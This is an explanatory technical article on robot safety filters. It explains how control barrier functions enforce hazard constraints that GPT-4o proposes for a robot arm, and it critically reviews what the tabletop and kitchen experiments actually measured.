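# Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation: Language-Model Safety Constraints Enforced by Control Barrier Functions

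## Robot safety filters before 2024 and the hazards they could not express

Most people would call it unsafe for a robot arm to carry a full cup of water over an open laptop, even if the arm passes well above it and touches nothing, because the water may spill. They wouldn't object if the arm carried a dry sponge along the same path. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Toronto built a control system for such cases. The system uses a large language model (LLM), a model that reads and writes text, to judge which combinations of objects are hazardous. It then uses a control barrier function (CBF), a technique from control theory, to keep the arm within the resulting limits.

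*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* defines a semantic constraint as a limit that depends on what the objects are. A geometric constraint, such as not hitting the table, depends only on shapes and positions. Engineers had good tools for geometric constraints well before 2024, and the new system uses those tools and relies on the same conditions for them to work.

### What a safety filter does

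A safety filter is a program between a controller and a robot that changes a command only when the command would break a safety constraint. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, divides a filter's work into monitoring and intervention. At every control step, the filter checks the controller's proposed command, then passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it. A command gets through only if a fallback strategy, such as braking to a stop, would still keep the robot safe afterwards, though the robot may never have to use that fallback.

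This is why the filter works with any controller. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in a state that passes the check under the fallback, the filtered robot stays safe under every possible task controller. The controller can be a partly trained neural network or even a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for motor racing that changes a human driver's actions as little as possible. One team can therefore design the filter without knowing the task while another designs the controller without worrying about safety.

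Hsu and colleagues reject the common complaint that safety filters promise absolute safety. They argue that a filter establishes conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failure. If the designer specified only collisions, the guarantee does not cover getting a laptop wet.

In principle, the least restrictive filter overrides only those commands that would make a later failure unavoidable. Engineers compute it by solving a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance over a grid of all the robot's states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. The arm that Brunke and colleagues used has seven joints, whose positions alone exceed that limit. CBFs give up the largest possible safe region, but a computer can repeat their calculation in milliseconds.

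### The barrier condition

The robot's state x is a list of numbers, such as its joint angles. The designer chooses a function h of the state, and the safe set is all states where h(x) is zero or more. The safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. In this theory, safety means only that the safe set is forward invariant.

Designers must choose h so that the safe set excludes states where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit an obstacle but is flying at it too fast to turn away.

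The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on the set's boundary. That gives a controller no guidance until the last instant. A designer could instead forbid h to decrease at all, but then a robot could never get closer to a wall than it already is. The modern condition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out together with its history, lies between these extremes:

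ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the command and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command. The function α is class K-infinity, meaning that it is increasing, unbounded and passes through the origin. As a result, h can fall quickly far inside the safe set, where α(h) is large, but cannot fall at all at the boundary, where α(h) is zero. The function h is a CBF if, at every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

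Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and can set its own speed directly. If h is the distance to the wall in metres and α(h) is 2h, where the constant 2 has the unit "per second", the condition limits the robot's speed of approach to 2h, because h falls at that speed. The robot may approach at 2 metres per second when it is one metre from the wall, and at 20 centimetres per second when it is ten centimetres away. Even if it always drives at this limit, the distance shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. A smaller constant lowers the speed limit at each distance but doesn't change the safe set. If noise pushes the robot across the boundary, h becomes negative and the same inequality requires h to rise, which brings the robot back.

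To turn the condition into a filter, engineers solve a small optimisation problem at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where u_des is the command that the controller asked for. In a robot whose motion depends linearly on its command, the constraint is linear in u. The problem is then a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, quick enough to solve in every control step. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall, so that the limit on its approach is 1 metre per second, and the controller requests 1.5 metres per second toward the wall and 0.4 along it. The QP returns 1 and 0.4. It trims only the dangerous part of the motion, and it returns a request that already satisfies the condition unchanged. Each further hazard adds one more inequality to the same program.

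Hsu and colleagues note that there is no general recipe for finding a valid h for a complicated robot. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that a real filter solves the QP at fixed intervals, which only approximates the guarantee. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still counts CBFs among the main approaches, but warns that correct optimisation is not enough without fresh state estimates, feasible corrective actions and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

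### Filters on robot arms

By 2022 CBFs were running on industrial arms in crowded spaces. In *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation*, Singletary, Guffey and colleagues (2022) put one on Flippy2, a Miso Robotics robot that lowers baskets of food into deep fryers and hangs them up to drain. Conventional planning software had already computed good trajectories for these jobs, but baskets shift, workers bump the equipment, and replanning from scratch is slow. Singletary and colleagues instead used the CBF to filter an old trajectory against the new positions of everything in the kitchen.

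Their h is the signed distance between the robot and its surroundings, which is positive when they are apart and equals minus the penetration depth when they overlap. Their α is a constant times h, as in the wall example, and the commands are joint velocities. An arm takes time to reach a commanded velocity, so they also proved that the guarantee holds for the full dynamics, provided that the low-level controller's tracking error decays exponentially at a rate greater than the constant in α and the arm starts with enough clearance to absorb the initial error.

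The kitchen model held 36 collision objects, including six baskets, three fryers, a hood vent and the glass pane between the robot and the staff. Each was a mesh of tens to hundreds of triangles. The team tested two movements, fryer to hanger and back, each with the neighbouring basket either submerged or hanging. They ran each of the four configurations 25 times with different starting trajectories and layouts, and none of the 100 runs had a collision. One call to the filter took 2 milliseconds on average. Filtering a whole movement took 223 milliseconds, compared with about 5.9 seconds for the planner TrajOpt. In the two example runs whose distances they plot, the arm was always within 11 centimetres of the surrounding structure, so the filter avoided collisions without keeping the arm far from obstacles.

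That h depends only on geometry, which engineers supplied in advance. It has the same value for a basket of dripping fries as for an empty basket of the same shape. The filter could not even distinguish a grasp from a collision, so the software had to stop treating the basket as an obstacle when the gripper was about to take hold of it, and the fryer as an obstacle when the arm was about to hang a basket there.

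The function h can represent hazards other than collisions. An engineer could define a column of forbidden space above a laptop and write a CBF for it in an afternoon. But the column should exist only while the arm holds water, and every other pair of objects needs its own judgement. A kitchen with 50 movable objects has 2,450 ordered pairs of a held object and a nearby one. Brunke and colleagues call specifying such constraints by hand tedious.

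Some household hazards are even harder to express because they depend on what the robot did earlier. The benchmark *SafeManip* (2026) includes a safety prompt for robots that covers both spills during pouring and cross-contamination, such as touching clean utensils after contact with raw food. A barrier function h that depends only on the arm's current position cannot represent cross-contamination, so the state would need to include some record of past contacts.

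### What language models added, and two forerunners

To keep a cup of water away from a laptop without an engineer's help, a robot must recognise both objects and judge that water can damage electronics. Mapping systems could already label objects, but mostly from a fixed list of classes. Models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase, let maps label almost anything a person can name. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text, can find an object from a description. LLMs can judge whether it is safe to hold a cup of water above a laptop, even if nobody has written a rule about cups or laptops. Roboticists had mostly used these models to plan tasks, write robot code and check behaviour. Brunke and colleagues considered the use of semantic understanding to constrain a robot's motion underexplored.

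It was not untouched. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Perception-Action Loop for Semantically Safe Navigation in Semi-Static Environments*, had already put object-level semantic estimates into a CBF, for a wheeled robot in rooms where furniture sometimes moves. Their map stores two facts about each object besides its shape. One is a label, likely static (a wall) or likely dynamic (a cart). The other is a consistency score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is that the object is still as the robot last mapped it. Near a single object their barrier function is, in essence,

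h = 3 × consistency × distance − buffer

with a buffer of 0.75 metres for static objects and 1.5 metres for dynamic ones. At a consistency of 0.9 the forbidden zone reaches about 28 centimetres from a static object and 56 from a dynamic one. If the score drops to 0.5, the zones grow to 50 centimetres and a full metre.

In one test, a real robot had to drive between a drawer unit on wheels and one with a flat base. With a predictive controller that used plain distance limits, it often got stuck in the gap because sensor noise kept moving the boundary. With an ordinary CBF, the robot drove through the middle, and with the semantic CBF it kept closer to the flat-based unit. In another test, when someone pushed a drawer unit, its consistency score fell, the forbidden zone grew and the robot changed course. The barrier function uses semantic information only to adjust the margin around an object,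 so the hazard is still a collision. The static and dynamic labels came from the designers, without the use of a language model.

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) came out in September 2024, a month before the paper by Brunke and colleagues. Its method lets a person add hazards to a robot's safety filter by describing them. For example, someone tells a ground robot to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The VLM OWLv2 draws a box around that area in the camera image, and the software uses depth data to project the box onto the floor as a no-go region. The filter then uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid-based game described above, to find every state from which the robot could no longer avoid the region, and takes over before the robot enters one of those states. This computation was practical because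 the robot's state has only three variables, its two floor coordinates and its heading. Each update also starts from the previous solution, which saves time.

Santos and colleagues compared four controllers in two simulated homes, testing every combination of with or without language input and with or without the safety filter. Only the controller with both satisfied the wall constraints and the spoken ones. The accuracy of the inferred region depended on the wording of the instruction. The region was 0.83 times the true area for "floormat and weights" but 4.04 times for "exercise station", which covered most of the room. An update took about three seconds in one study, and a warning that came too late left the robot partly inside the forbidden area, with only a best-effort way out. The team also wrote that future work should calibrate the VLM's output, since the reachability analysis does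 not ensure that the box is in the right place.

Brunke and colleagues conclude that, to the best of their knowledge, their work is "the first to integrate semantics and robot control with formal safety guarantees". Read literally, that claim is too broad. It is arguable whether the work of Qian and colleagues contradicts it. They rely on CBF theory, but they call their two adjustments heuristics, replace the barrier condition with a linear approximation and offer no proof for the complete loop. Still, the omission is odd, since Siqi Zhou and Angela Schoellig co-wrote both papers and their laboratory's web page, Dynamic Systems Lab's *Semantic Control for Robotics*, lists the two under one project. The work of Santos and colleagues is harder to discount. Their guarantee depends on the VLM marking the right region and the update arriving in time, but the guarantee of Brunke and colleagues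 also depends on the map and the LLM's list of hazards being right. Both conditional guarantees should therefore count if either does, and the two projects are only a month apart, which makes them concurrent at best.

The robots in the two earlier systems carried nothing, so neither system had hazards that depended on the object in the gripper. Santos and colleagues also needed a person to notice and name the danger, whereas Brunke and colleagues had the LLM propose hazards from a list of the objects on the table. Their hazards included the speed of approach and the tilt of the cup as well as forbidden places.

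## The 2024 method: from camera images to limits on motion

Suppose a robot arm must carry a cup of water across a table, with an open laptop in the way. Brunke and colleagues' system turns this scene into limits on the arm's joint velocities. It first maps the table and lists the hazards. A filter then checks the arm's commands 30 times a second.

### Mapping the table

A camera that records colour and depth takes 50 to 200 images from different viewpoints, and tracking software works out where the camera was for each one. The robot has models of the table, its own body and the objects it will carry, but it has no advance information about where the objects in the scene are. In the tabletop tests, nothing moved unless the robot moved it.

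To merge the images into a map of separate objects, the team follows a method that Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues (2023) developed for wheeled and legged robots in *ConceptGraphs*. A segmentation model outlines the separate regions in each image without naming them. CLIP then converts each region into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for pictures and phrases with similar meanings. The team uses the depth data to turn each region into a point cloud, a set of measured points in space. The map also draws on *OpenMask3D* (Takmaz, Fedele and colleagues, 2023), which likewise computes one embedding per object, whereas earlier methods computed one for every point.

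The same laptop appears in many of the images, so the software must decide whether a new region belongs to an object already in the map. Gu and colleagues add two scores, each between 0 and 1. The geometric score is the share of the new points that lie within 2.5 centimetres of the mapped object's points, and the semantic score measures how similar the two embeddings are. If the sum exceeds 1.1, the region joins the best-matching object. Otherwise it starts a new one. A new view of the laptop might have a geometric score of 0.7 and a semantic score of 0.9 and be merged with it, while a mouse touching the laptop might score only 0.1 and 0.75 and stay separate. Because the threshold is above 1, even a region with a perfect semantic score must overlap the object in space to join it, so two identical laptops stay separate. Each merge adds the new points to the object's cloud and averages the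 embeddings.

The map now holds a point cloud and an embedding for the laptop, but no name. To name the laptop, the system compares its embedding with CLIP's embeddings of 200 category names and picks the closest. The names come from ScanNet200, a list of the 200 most frequent of 550 object categories in scans of indoor rooms, which Rozenberszki, Litany and Dai compiled in *Language-Grounded Indoor 3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (2022).

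This last step limits object names to those on the list, so only the map's embeddings are open-vocabulary, although Brunke and colleagues use the term for the whole map. An object that is missing from the list gets the name of the nearest category on it, and the language model later receives only that name. Listed objects can get wrong names too, and no later stage checks the labels. When Gu and colleagues tested closest-name labelling on scans of whole rooms, its accuracy averaged about 41% across categories. That figure probably doesn't carry over to a table with a few well-photographed objects, which is much easier to label.

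### Hazard queries

OpenAI's model GPT-4o supplies the judgement that water endangers a laptop. Its prompt gives several worked examples, followed by the real request, which describes the scene and names the object in the gripper and one other object. The system repeats this request for every object in the scene. It also asks about each possible hazard separately, because Brunke and colleagues got less accurate answers when they requested the whole list at once. The system asks each question several times and takes the majority answer, which removes occasional mistakes but not one that GPT-4o makes every time.

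The answers fill three sets. For the cup of water and the laptop they are:

- unsafe spatial relationships: {(laptop, above)}
- behaviour: {(laptop, caution)}
- pose: {constrained rotation}

The first set lists places where the held object must not go. GPT-4o considers 12 relationships, including "above", "under" and "around". For example, one entry might keep a lit candle from going under a balloon. The second set lists objects the arm should approach more slowly than usual. The third set depends only on what the arm is holding, since a full cup should stay upright wherever it is.

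All these answers are chosen from fixed options, and none contains a number. The size of the space above the laptop comes from depth measurements, and engineers decide how much "caution" slows the robot.

GPT-4o judges hazards from text alone. The method uses camera images earlier, for the point clouds and the CLIP labels, and sometimes for the scene description, which either the user writes or a VLM infers from a few images. Details that a person at the table would see, such as a lid on the cup or a closed case around the laptop, reach GPT-4o only if an object's name or the description includes them. If the request left out the word "water" and called the held object a "cup", GPT-4o would have to infer what was inside.

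### The forbidden column above the laptop

The pair (laptop, above) now has to become a barrier function h of the position of the end effector, the gripper at the end of the arm. Brunke and colleagues build this function from a superquadric, a smooth adjustable shape that ranges from an ellipsoid to a rounded box:

g(x, y, z) = ( |x/a_x|^(2/ε₂) + |y/a_y|^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/a_z|^(2/ε₁)

Here x, y and z are the end effector's coordinates, measured from the shape's centre along the shape's axes, and the three values of a are its half-lengths along those axes. The parameter ε₂ controls the shape's outline as seen along the z axis, and ε₁ controls its profile along that axis, which is vertical for the column above a laptop. If both equal 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and as they approach 0, its edges sharpen until it is a box.

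Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Superquadric Recovery*, describe g as an inside-outside function, because it equals 1 on the surface, less than 1 inside and more than 1 outside. The barrier function is therefore

h = g − 1

The paper by Liu and colleagues also gives an algorithm for fitting the shape. Measured point clouds contain stray points, which distort the fit if every point counts equally. The algorithm estimates how likely each point is to be an outlier, adjusts the shape with less weight on the likely outliers, and repeats. This process can get stuck because very different parameter values can describe nearly the same shape, and only some of them lead to a better fit. When progress stops, the algorithm switches to one of these alternatives and continues from there.

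To cover the space above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's point cloud, lifts the copy to a height outside the robot's workspace, and fits one superquadric to both clouds. The resulting column is too tall for the arm to pass over, whereas a superquadric around the laptop alone would only prevent collisions. Brunke and colleagues define similar shapes for the other relationships.

An open laptop is L-shaped from the side, so a single convex shape around it would also cover the empty space between the keyboard and the screen. Plane-detection software or a learned model first splits the point cloud into these two parts, and the method fits a separate shape to each. Each part has its own h, and the arm must keep both values at or above zero.

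These functions take a single point as input, the position of the end effector. Unless the fitted shape includes a margin, the rim of a wide cup held by the robot can extend over the laptop while that point is still outside the column above it.

### Caution as a speed limit

For the robot that drove toward a wall, h was a distance in metres, so α(h) was the speed limit. A superquadric's h has no unit, and it changes faster in some places than in others. The speed limit for an end effector heading straight for the column is therefore α(h) divided by the slope of h, the amount by which h changes per metre.

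When the hazard list contains (laptop, caution), the filter uses a smaller α for the laptop. The simplest way is to multiply the usual α by a number between 0 and 1. In a demonstration of this setting, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for normal motion and α(h) = h²/4 for cautious motion.

As an illustration, with dimensions not taken from the experiments, suppose a column has an elliptical cross-section with a half-width of 0.20 metres in the direction of the arm, and both shape parameters are 1. The end effector is level with the column's centre and 0.30 metres from it along that axis. Then g is (0.30/0.20)² = 2.25, so h is 1.25. The slope of h is 2 × 0.30/0.20² = 15 per metre. With α(h) = h², h may fall by at most about 1.56 per second. Dividing by 15 gives a speed limit of 0.104 metres per second toward the column. The table compares this position with one much closer to the column.

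| Distance from centre | Gap to column | h | Slope of h | Speed limit, normal | Speed limit, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 10 cm | 1.25 | 15 per metre | 0.104 m/s | 0.026 m/s |
| 0.22 m | 2 cm | 0.21 | 11 per metre | 0.004 m/s | 0.001 m/s |

If the arm always moves as fast as the limit allows, it takes about 4 seconds to go from the first position to the second in normal motion and about 16 seconds in cautious motion. As with the wall, it never reaches the boundary.

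The limits depend on the fitted shape as well as on α. A column with straighter sides has a smaller ε₁, which makes h grow faster with distance. With ε₁ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the normal limit at 0.30 metres rises from 0.10 to 0.24 metres per second, even though the gap is still 10 centimetres. So "caution" reduces the limit to a quarter of its normal value at the same place, but does not set a fixed speed.

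The plain square also fails outside the safe set. If an error carried the end effector into the column, h would be negative but h² would still be positive, so the condition would allow h to fall further. For the filter to push the arm back out, α(h) has to be negative there, for example −h².

### Keeping the cup upright

Staying out of the column does not stop the arm from tipping the cup beside it. Brunke and colleagues first write the limit on rotation as a hard constraint:

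Δψ_min ≤ log(R_des R_curᵀ)^∨ − ψ ≤ Δψ_max

R_des is the orientation that the end effector had when it picked the cup up, and R_cur is its current orientation. The product R_des R_curᵀ is the rotation that would bring it back. The logarithm and the symbol ∨ turn that rotation into a three-number vector whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. The term ψ = J_o(q) u Δt is the rotation that the proposed command would add by the next control step. The matrix J_o(q) converts joint velocities u into the end effector's rate of rotation at joint positions q, and Δt is the length of the step. The middle expression is the error that would remain one step later, and the outer terms are the tolerances. If the cup already leans 3 degrees and the command would tip it 2 degrees further, the predicted error is 5 degrees, and a tolerance of 4 degrees would rule the command out.

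The system on the robot did not enforce this constraint. With so many other limits in force, there might be no command that satisfied all of them, so the team replaced the hard limit with a penalty made of two costs:

L_rot = ( ‖log(R_des R_curᵀ)^∨ − ψ‖², ‖ψ‖² )

The first penalty grows with the predicted error and the second with the speed of rotation. The penalties are scaled by two weights, w_rot, which are positive for a cup of water and zero when the end effector may rotate freely. A tilt therefore raises a command's penalty but no longer rules the command out.

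Both versions are stricter than needed to prevent spills. They count rotation about every axis, including the vertical one, although turning an upright cup in place spills nothing.

### The complete program

An operator steers the end effector from a keyboard, or an automatic motion policy does so. Software converts the requested movement into joint velocities, u_cmd. The filter then solves a QP for the velocities u that it will actually send to the arm:

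minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² + w_rotᵀ L_rot(q, u) over u in U, subject to

ḣ_sem(q, u) ≥ −α_sem(h_sem(q))

ḣ_env(q, u) ≥ −α_env(h_env(q))

ḣ_self(q, u) ≥ −α_self(h_self(q))

ḣ_lim(q, u) ≥ −α_lim(h_lim(q))

The first term of the cost keeps the result close to the request, and the second is the rotation penalty. Each line below the cost stands for a group of inequalities. The semantic group, h_sem, has one for each forbidden shape, such as the column over the keyboard. The environment group, h_env, prevents collisions using superquadrics fitted to the objects themselves, and the caution setting can reduce its α as well. For h_self, the filter uses spheres placed along the arm to keep the arm's parts from hitting each other. The last group, h_lim, keeps the joint angles and velocities within their permitted ranges.

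The column is a region of space, but the filter controls joints. A matrix called the Jacobian, J(q), connects the two by converting joint velocities into the velocity of the end effector. For the column,

ḣ_sem = (∂h_sem/∂x_ee) J(q) u

where x_ee is the end effector's position and the first factor is the slope of h in each direction. At any given moment the slope and the Jacobian are fixed numbers, so the constraint is linear in u. The rotation ψ is linear in u too, which makes the penalty quadratic. The workshop version of the paper, which Brunke and colleagues published in 2025, adds that U, the set of allowed inputs, is bounded and has flat sides. The problem is therefore a convex QP. Like Singletary and colleagues, the team assumes that a lower-level controller makes the joints follow the velocities that come out.

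If the operator drives the cup straight at the laptop from 10 centimetres away at 0.2 metres per second, the column in the worked example would slow its approach to 0.026 metres per second. The filter minimises the change to the commanded joint velocities, not to the cup's movement, so the correction can also change the cup's sideways motion a little. The filter does not plan a route, so the cup gets around the laptop only if the corrected command still includes some motion along the edge of the column.

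For a dry sponge, GPT-4o's answers include no unsafe relationship with the laptop, no caution and no limit on rotation. The QP then has no semantic constraints and the rotation weights are zero, but the three geometric groups remain. In a demonstration on Brunke and colleagues' project page, the arm carries the sponge over the laptop at normal speed and may turn it freely, as long as it hits nothing. The semantic constraints become active when the arm picks up the cup and inactive again once it has put the cup down.

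## The experiments of 2024 and 2025 and what they measured

Brunke and colleagues tested the system on a Franka FR3 arm. Their preprint of October 2024 reports a test of GPT-4o's hazard judgements and two kinds of tabletop run. In one, a person steered the arm from a keyboard. In the other, a simple automatic controller picked objects up and put them down across a crowded table. The filter ran at 30 Hz in the preprint and at 45 Hz in the journal version of May 2025, which added a user study and kitchen tasks with learned motion policies.

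### GPT-4o's hazard lists

The team wrote a reference set of more than 50 correct constraints and compared GPT-4o's answers with it. The set covered forbidden places, caution and pose, and included objects and scenes that the robot never encountered. Recall is the share of the reference constraints that GPT-4o found, and precision is the share of GPT-4o's constraints that were in the reference set.

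When one prompt asked for all the hazards at once, recall was 78% and precision 29%. Asking about one possible hazard at a time raised recall to 99% and precision to 60%. For every 100 true constraints, those percentages work out as follows:

| Prompt | Found | Missed | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 78 | 22 | about 191 |
| One question at a time | 99 | 1 | about 66 |

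The last column follows from the precision. If 99 correct constraints make up 60% of GPT-4o's list, the list has 165 entries, and 66 of them are not in the reference set.

The better prompt requires many more questions. On a table with 17 objects, one of them in the gripper, each of the other 16 needs 12 questions about spatial relationships and one about caution. With a single question about rotation, the total is 209, before any repeats for the majority vote.

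A missed hazard is usually worse than an extra one, because the filter gives no protection against a hazard that isn't on the list. But each extra constraint can add a forbidden region or a slower approach near a harmless object, and several together can block every route to the place where the cup should go. Some of the 66 may be sensible warnings that the team left out of the reference set. Brunke and colleagues do not break them down, so it is unclear how many were.

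The 99% is also less certain than it looks. The team adjusted the prompt until its accuracy on validation data was satisfactory, and they do not state whether the published scores come from different data. The set was small too. If it had 70 constraints and GPT-4o missed one, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would extend to 8%.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and nobody appears to have rerun this test with a newer one. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent, in which models saw an image of each scene instead of a list of labels. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o missed 25% of the hazards and GPT-6 missed 2.5%. GPT-4o also rejected about 80% of the tasks it should have accepted, while GPT-6 rejected none of them. These results suggest that a current model would add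 fewer unnecessary constraints to Brunke and colleagues' lists, though recall on those lists had little room to improve.

### Violations under keyboard control

The main robot experiment used three tabletop scenes: one with books, one with a laptop and books, and one with balloons and a paper towel. The arm held a dry sponge, a cup of water, a lit candle, a knife or nothing, in eight combinations of scene and object. For each combination, an operator drove five trajectories with no filter, five with a geometric filter and five with the full semantic filter, or 40 per method. The geometric filter was the same program as the semantic filter, without the semantic constraints.

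The table gives the average percentage of time steps in which the arm broke at least one constraint of any kind, including collisions and joint limits.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
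| Laptop, books | cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

Avoiding collisions was enough in three of the eight combinations: a dry sponge near books, an empty gripper, and a cup of water near balloons and a paper towel. A person would expect no forbidden places in these cases. In the other five, the arm still violated safety constraints 31% to 65% of the time with the geometric filter. The filter made almost no difference for the candle near the balloons, because the arm could be in a dangerous place without touching anything.

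The percentages without semantic constraints depend heavily on how the operator steered the robot. With the geometric filter and the cup near the books, the standard deviation across five trajectories was 33 percentage points. The percentages show that the operator's commands left plenty for a semantic filter to correct, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would endanger a laptop.

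Brunke and colleagues counted a violation when the robot broke a constraint that the system itself had built from its map and GPT-4o's answers, so the zeros in the last column mean only that the robot obeyed those constraints. If GPT-4o had failed to list the laptop as a hazard, the system would have built no constraint above it, and the arm could have carried water over the keyboard and still scored 0%. The score could also have missed a hazard if the region fitted above the laptop were too narrow, or if the rim of the cup crossed the boundary while the end effector stayed outside. An unnecessary constraint would make the geometric filter look worse than it was, because crossing a harmless region would count as a violation.

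The zero violation counts show that the arm stayed within the limits the filter set. It could have broken them, because a physical arm does not follow velocity commands perfectly, the filter acts only at intervals, and a QP with many constraints may have no solution. The counts do not show whether the list of hazards was right, and the team reports no measurements of spilled water or heated balloons. Tilt probably did not enter the counts, because the filter penalises rotation without setting a limit that the arm could break.

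The sample of forty trajectories is also small. If they were independent samples of normal use, zero violations would still be compatible with violations in up to 7% of trajectories, at 95% confidence. For the 25 trajectories in the five combinations where semantic constraints made a difference, the upper limit is 11%.

The project's summary for its funder, *Deployable Decision-Making* in the European Union's CORDIS database of funded research, is less precise about this. It describes the outcome as "100% compliance with both types of constraints", geometric and semantic. That is accurate if "constraints" means the ones the system generated, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the robot never did anything a person would call unsafe, which nobody measured.

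### Caution, rotation and a crowded table

Three smaller demonstrations tested the other parts of the filter. In the first, the arm carried a cup of water toward the same boundary in the books scene, once with the normal setting and once with the cautious one. With the cautious setting, the arm approached more slowly, and the recorded rate of decrease in h stayed below the cautious limit. The team set the level of caution by hand to compare the two settings on one constraint, so the demonstration tested the speed limit but not GPT-4o's decision about when to apply it.

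The second concerned rotation. When the gripper held the cup of water and the rotation penalty was active, the end effector's median rotation speed was 75.39% lower than with the dry sponge and no penalty. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, was 45.67% smaller. Because the object changed along with the penalty, a run with the cup and no penalty would have been needed to isolate the penalty's effect. Rotation speed is also an indirect measure of spilling, because a cup that tips at 2 degrees per second has leaned 40 degrees after 20 seconds. The filter penalises accumulated tilt too, but Brunke and colleagues do not report the largest angle the cup reached, which would have been a more useful measure.

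The third demonstration used 17 objects, some of them stacked, including a laptop, a mouse, a power strip, a fan and a first-aid kit. The underlying controller drove the end effector toward its goal and had no information about safety. The robot first carried the sponge over the laptop, then took the cup back across the table. With the cup, the filter slowed the arm and steered it around the laptop, and the robot placed the cup on the other side. This is the best evidence that the parts work together in clutter and that the filter restricts the arm less when the object is harmless. However, the evidence is only two representative sequences, and the team doesn't report the number of attempts.

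### Learned policies in a kitchen

A filter should work with any controller, and the kitchen experiments tested this with diffusion policies. A diffusion policy is a neural network that learns a task from human demonstrations and generates its next few movements by gradually refining random noise. The team trained policies for five transport tasks, each with a different hazard. Brunke and colleagues list them in the workshop version:

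| Forbidden relationship | Hazard |
|---|---|
| metal cup inside microwave | fire |
| plastic box on stove | toxic fumes |
| bottle of water around egg | breaking the egg |
| spray can on stove | explosion |
| fork around power strip | electric shock |

The team ran each policy with the semantic filter and with the geometric filter, compared the values of the semantic barrier function h, and concluded that the semantic filter prevented the unsafe actions. As on the tabletop, h describes a region that the system had built, so this experiment also tests enforcement. The team rescaled the values of h, so they cannot be read as distances. The data come from five trials per task plus "augmented data", and the team does not explain how it produced the added data.

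The kitchen presents a much wider range of hazards than spilled water, including some that the robot cannot avoid by taking a different path. The cup of water could go around the laptop and still reach its destination. But if a policy directs the arm to put a metal cup in a microwave, the destination itself is forbidden. The filter can only keep the arm out, so the robot is left holding the cup while the policy keeps outputting the same movement. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues treat this case as a task to refuse before the robot starts, and reserve motion corrections for hazards that a different path can avoid.

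### The user study

Engineers train diffusion policies on demonstrations that people record by steering the robot, so a filter could also keep unsafe movements out of the training data. To test this, the team had users carry a bottle by remote control with and without the filter. Users completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and they violated constraints 0% of the time with it and 5% without it.

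Each transport took about 27 seconds with the filter and 30 without it. Brunke and colleagues do not report the number of participants, the variation between them or the order in which they used the two settings. If participants used the filter second, practice alone could account for the three-second difference. The team concludes only that the filter made the data safer without slowing collection, and the results support that for this one task.

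Without a filter, these users, who were trying to finish a job, spent 5% of the time in violation, while the operator's averages in the tabletop tests ranged from 11% to 70%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the tabletop trajectories contained many more unsafe commands than ordinary work would.

### Missing figures on task completion

Brunke and colleagues report task completion only for the user study, as completions per hour. They give no success rates or completion times for the keyboard trajectories, the pick-and-place runs or the kitchen policies. This matters because an arm that starts in a safe position and never moves also has zero violations. They also do not report how often the QP had no solution, a problem that Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026), in *SQ-CBF*, later found in a related collision filter.

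Filtering can sharply reduce a learned policy's success rate. Later in 2025, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, by Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, tested a CBF collision filter on diffusion policies in three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle. Two of the team, Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig, had also worked on the semantic filter. The policies succeeded in 91% of runs with their usual controller and no filter, and in 4% with the CBF. Part of that drop came from converting the policies' commands into joint movements, which lowered success to 70% even with the safety intervention switched off. On a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, the CBF version succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for a filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path.

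Römer and colleagues attribute the failures to how a CBF changes the robot's path. A diffusion policy is reliable near the movements in its demonstrations, but a sideways correction can take the arm to positions that no demonstration covered, and the policy often fails to recover. The semantic filter corrects commands in the same way, so the kitchen policies could have had the same problem. It may have been much milder, because the objects did not move and the filter did not have to move the arm out of the way of anything. Success rates for the egg and power-strip tasks with the filter on and off would have shown how much the filter reduced the policies' performance.

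## Where the guarantee stops, and how later systems tried to extend it

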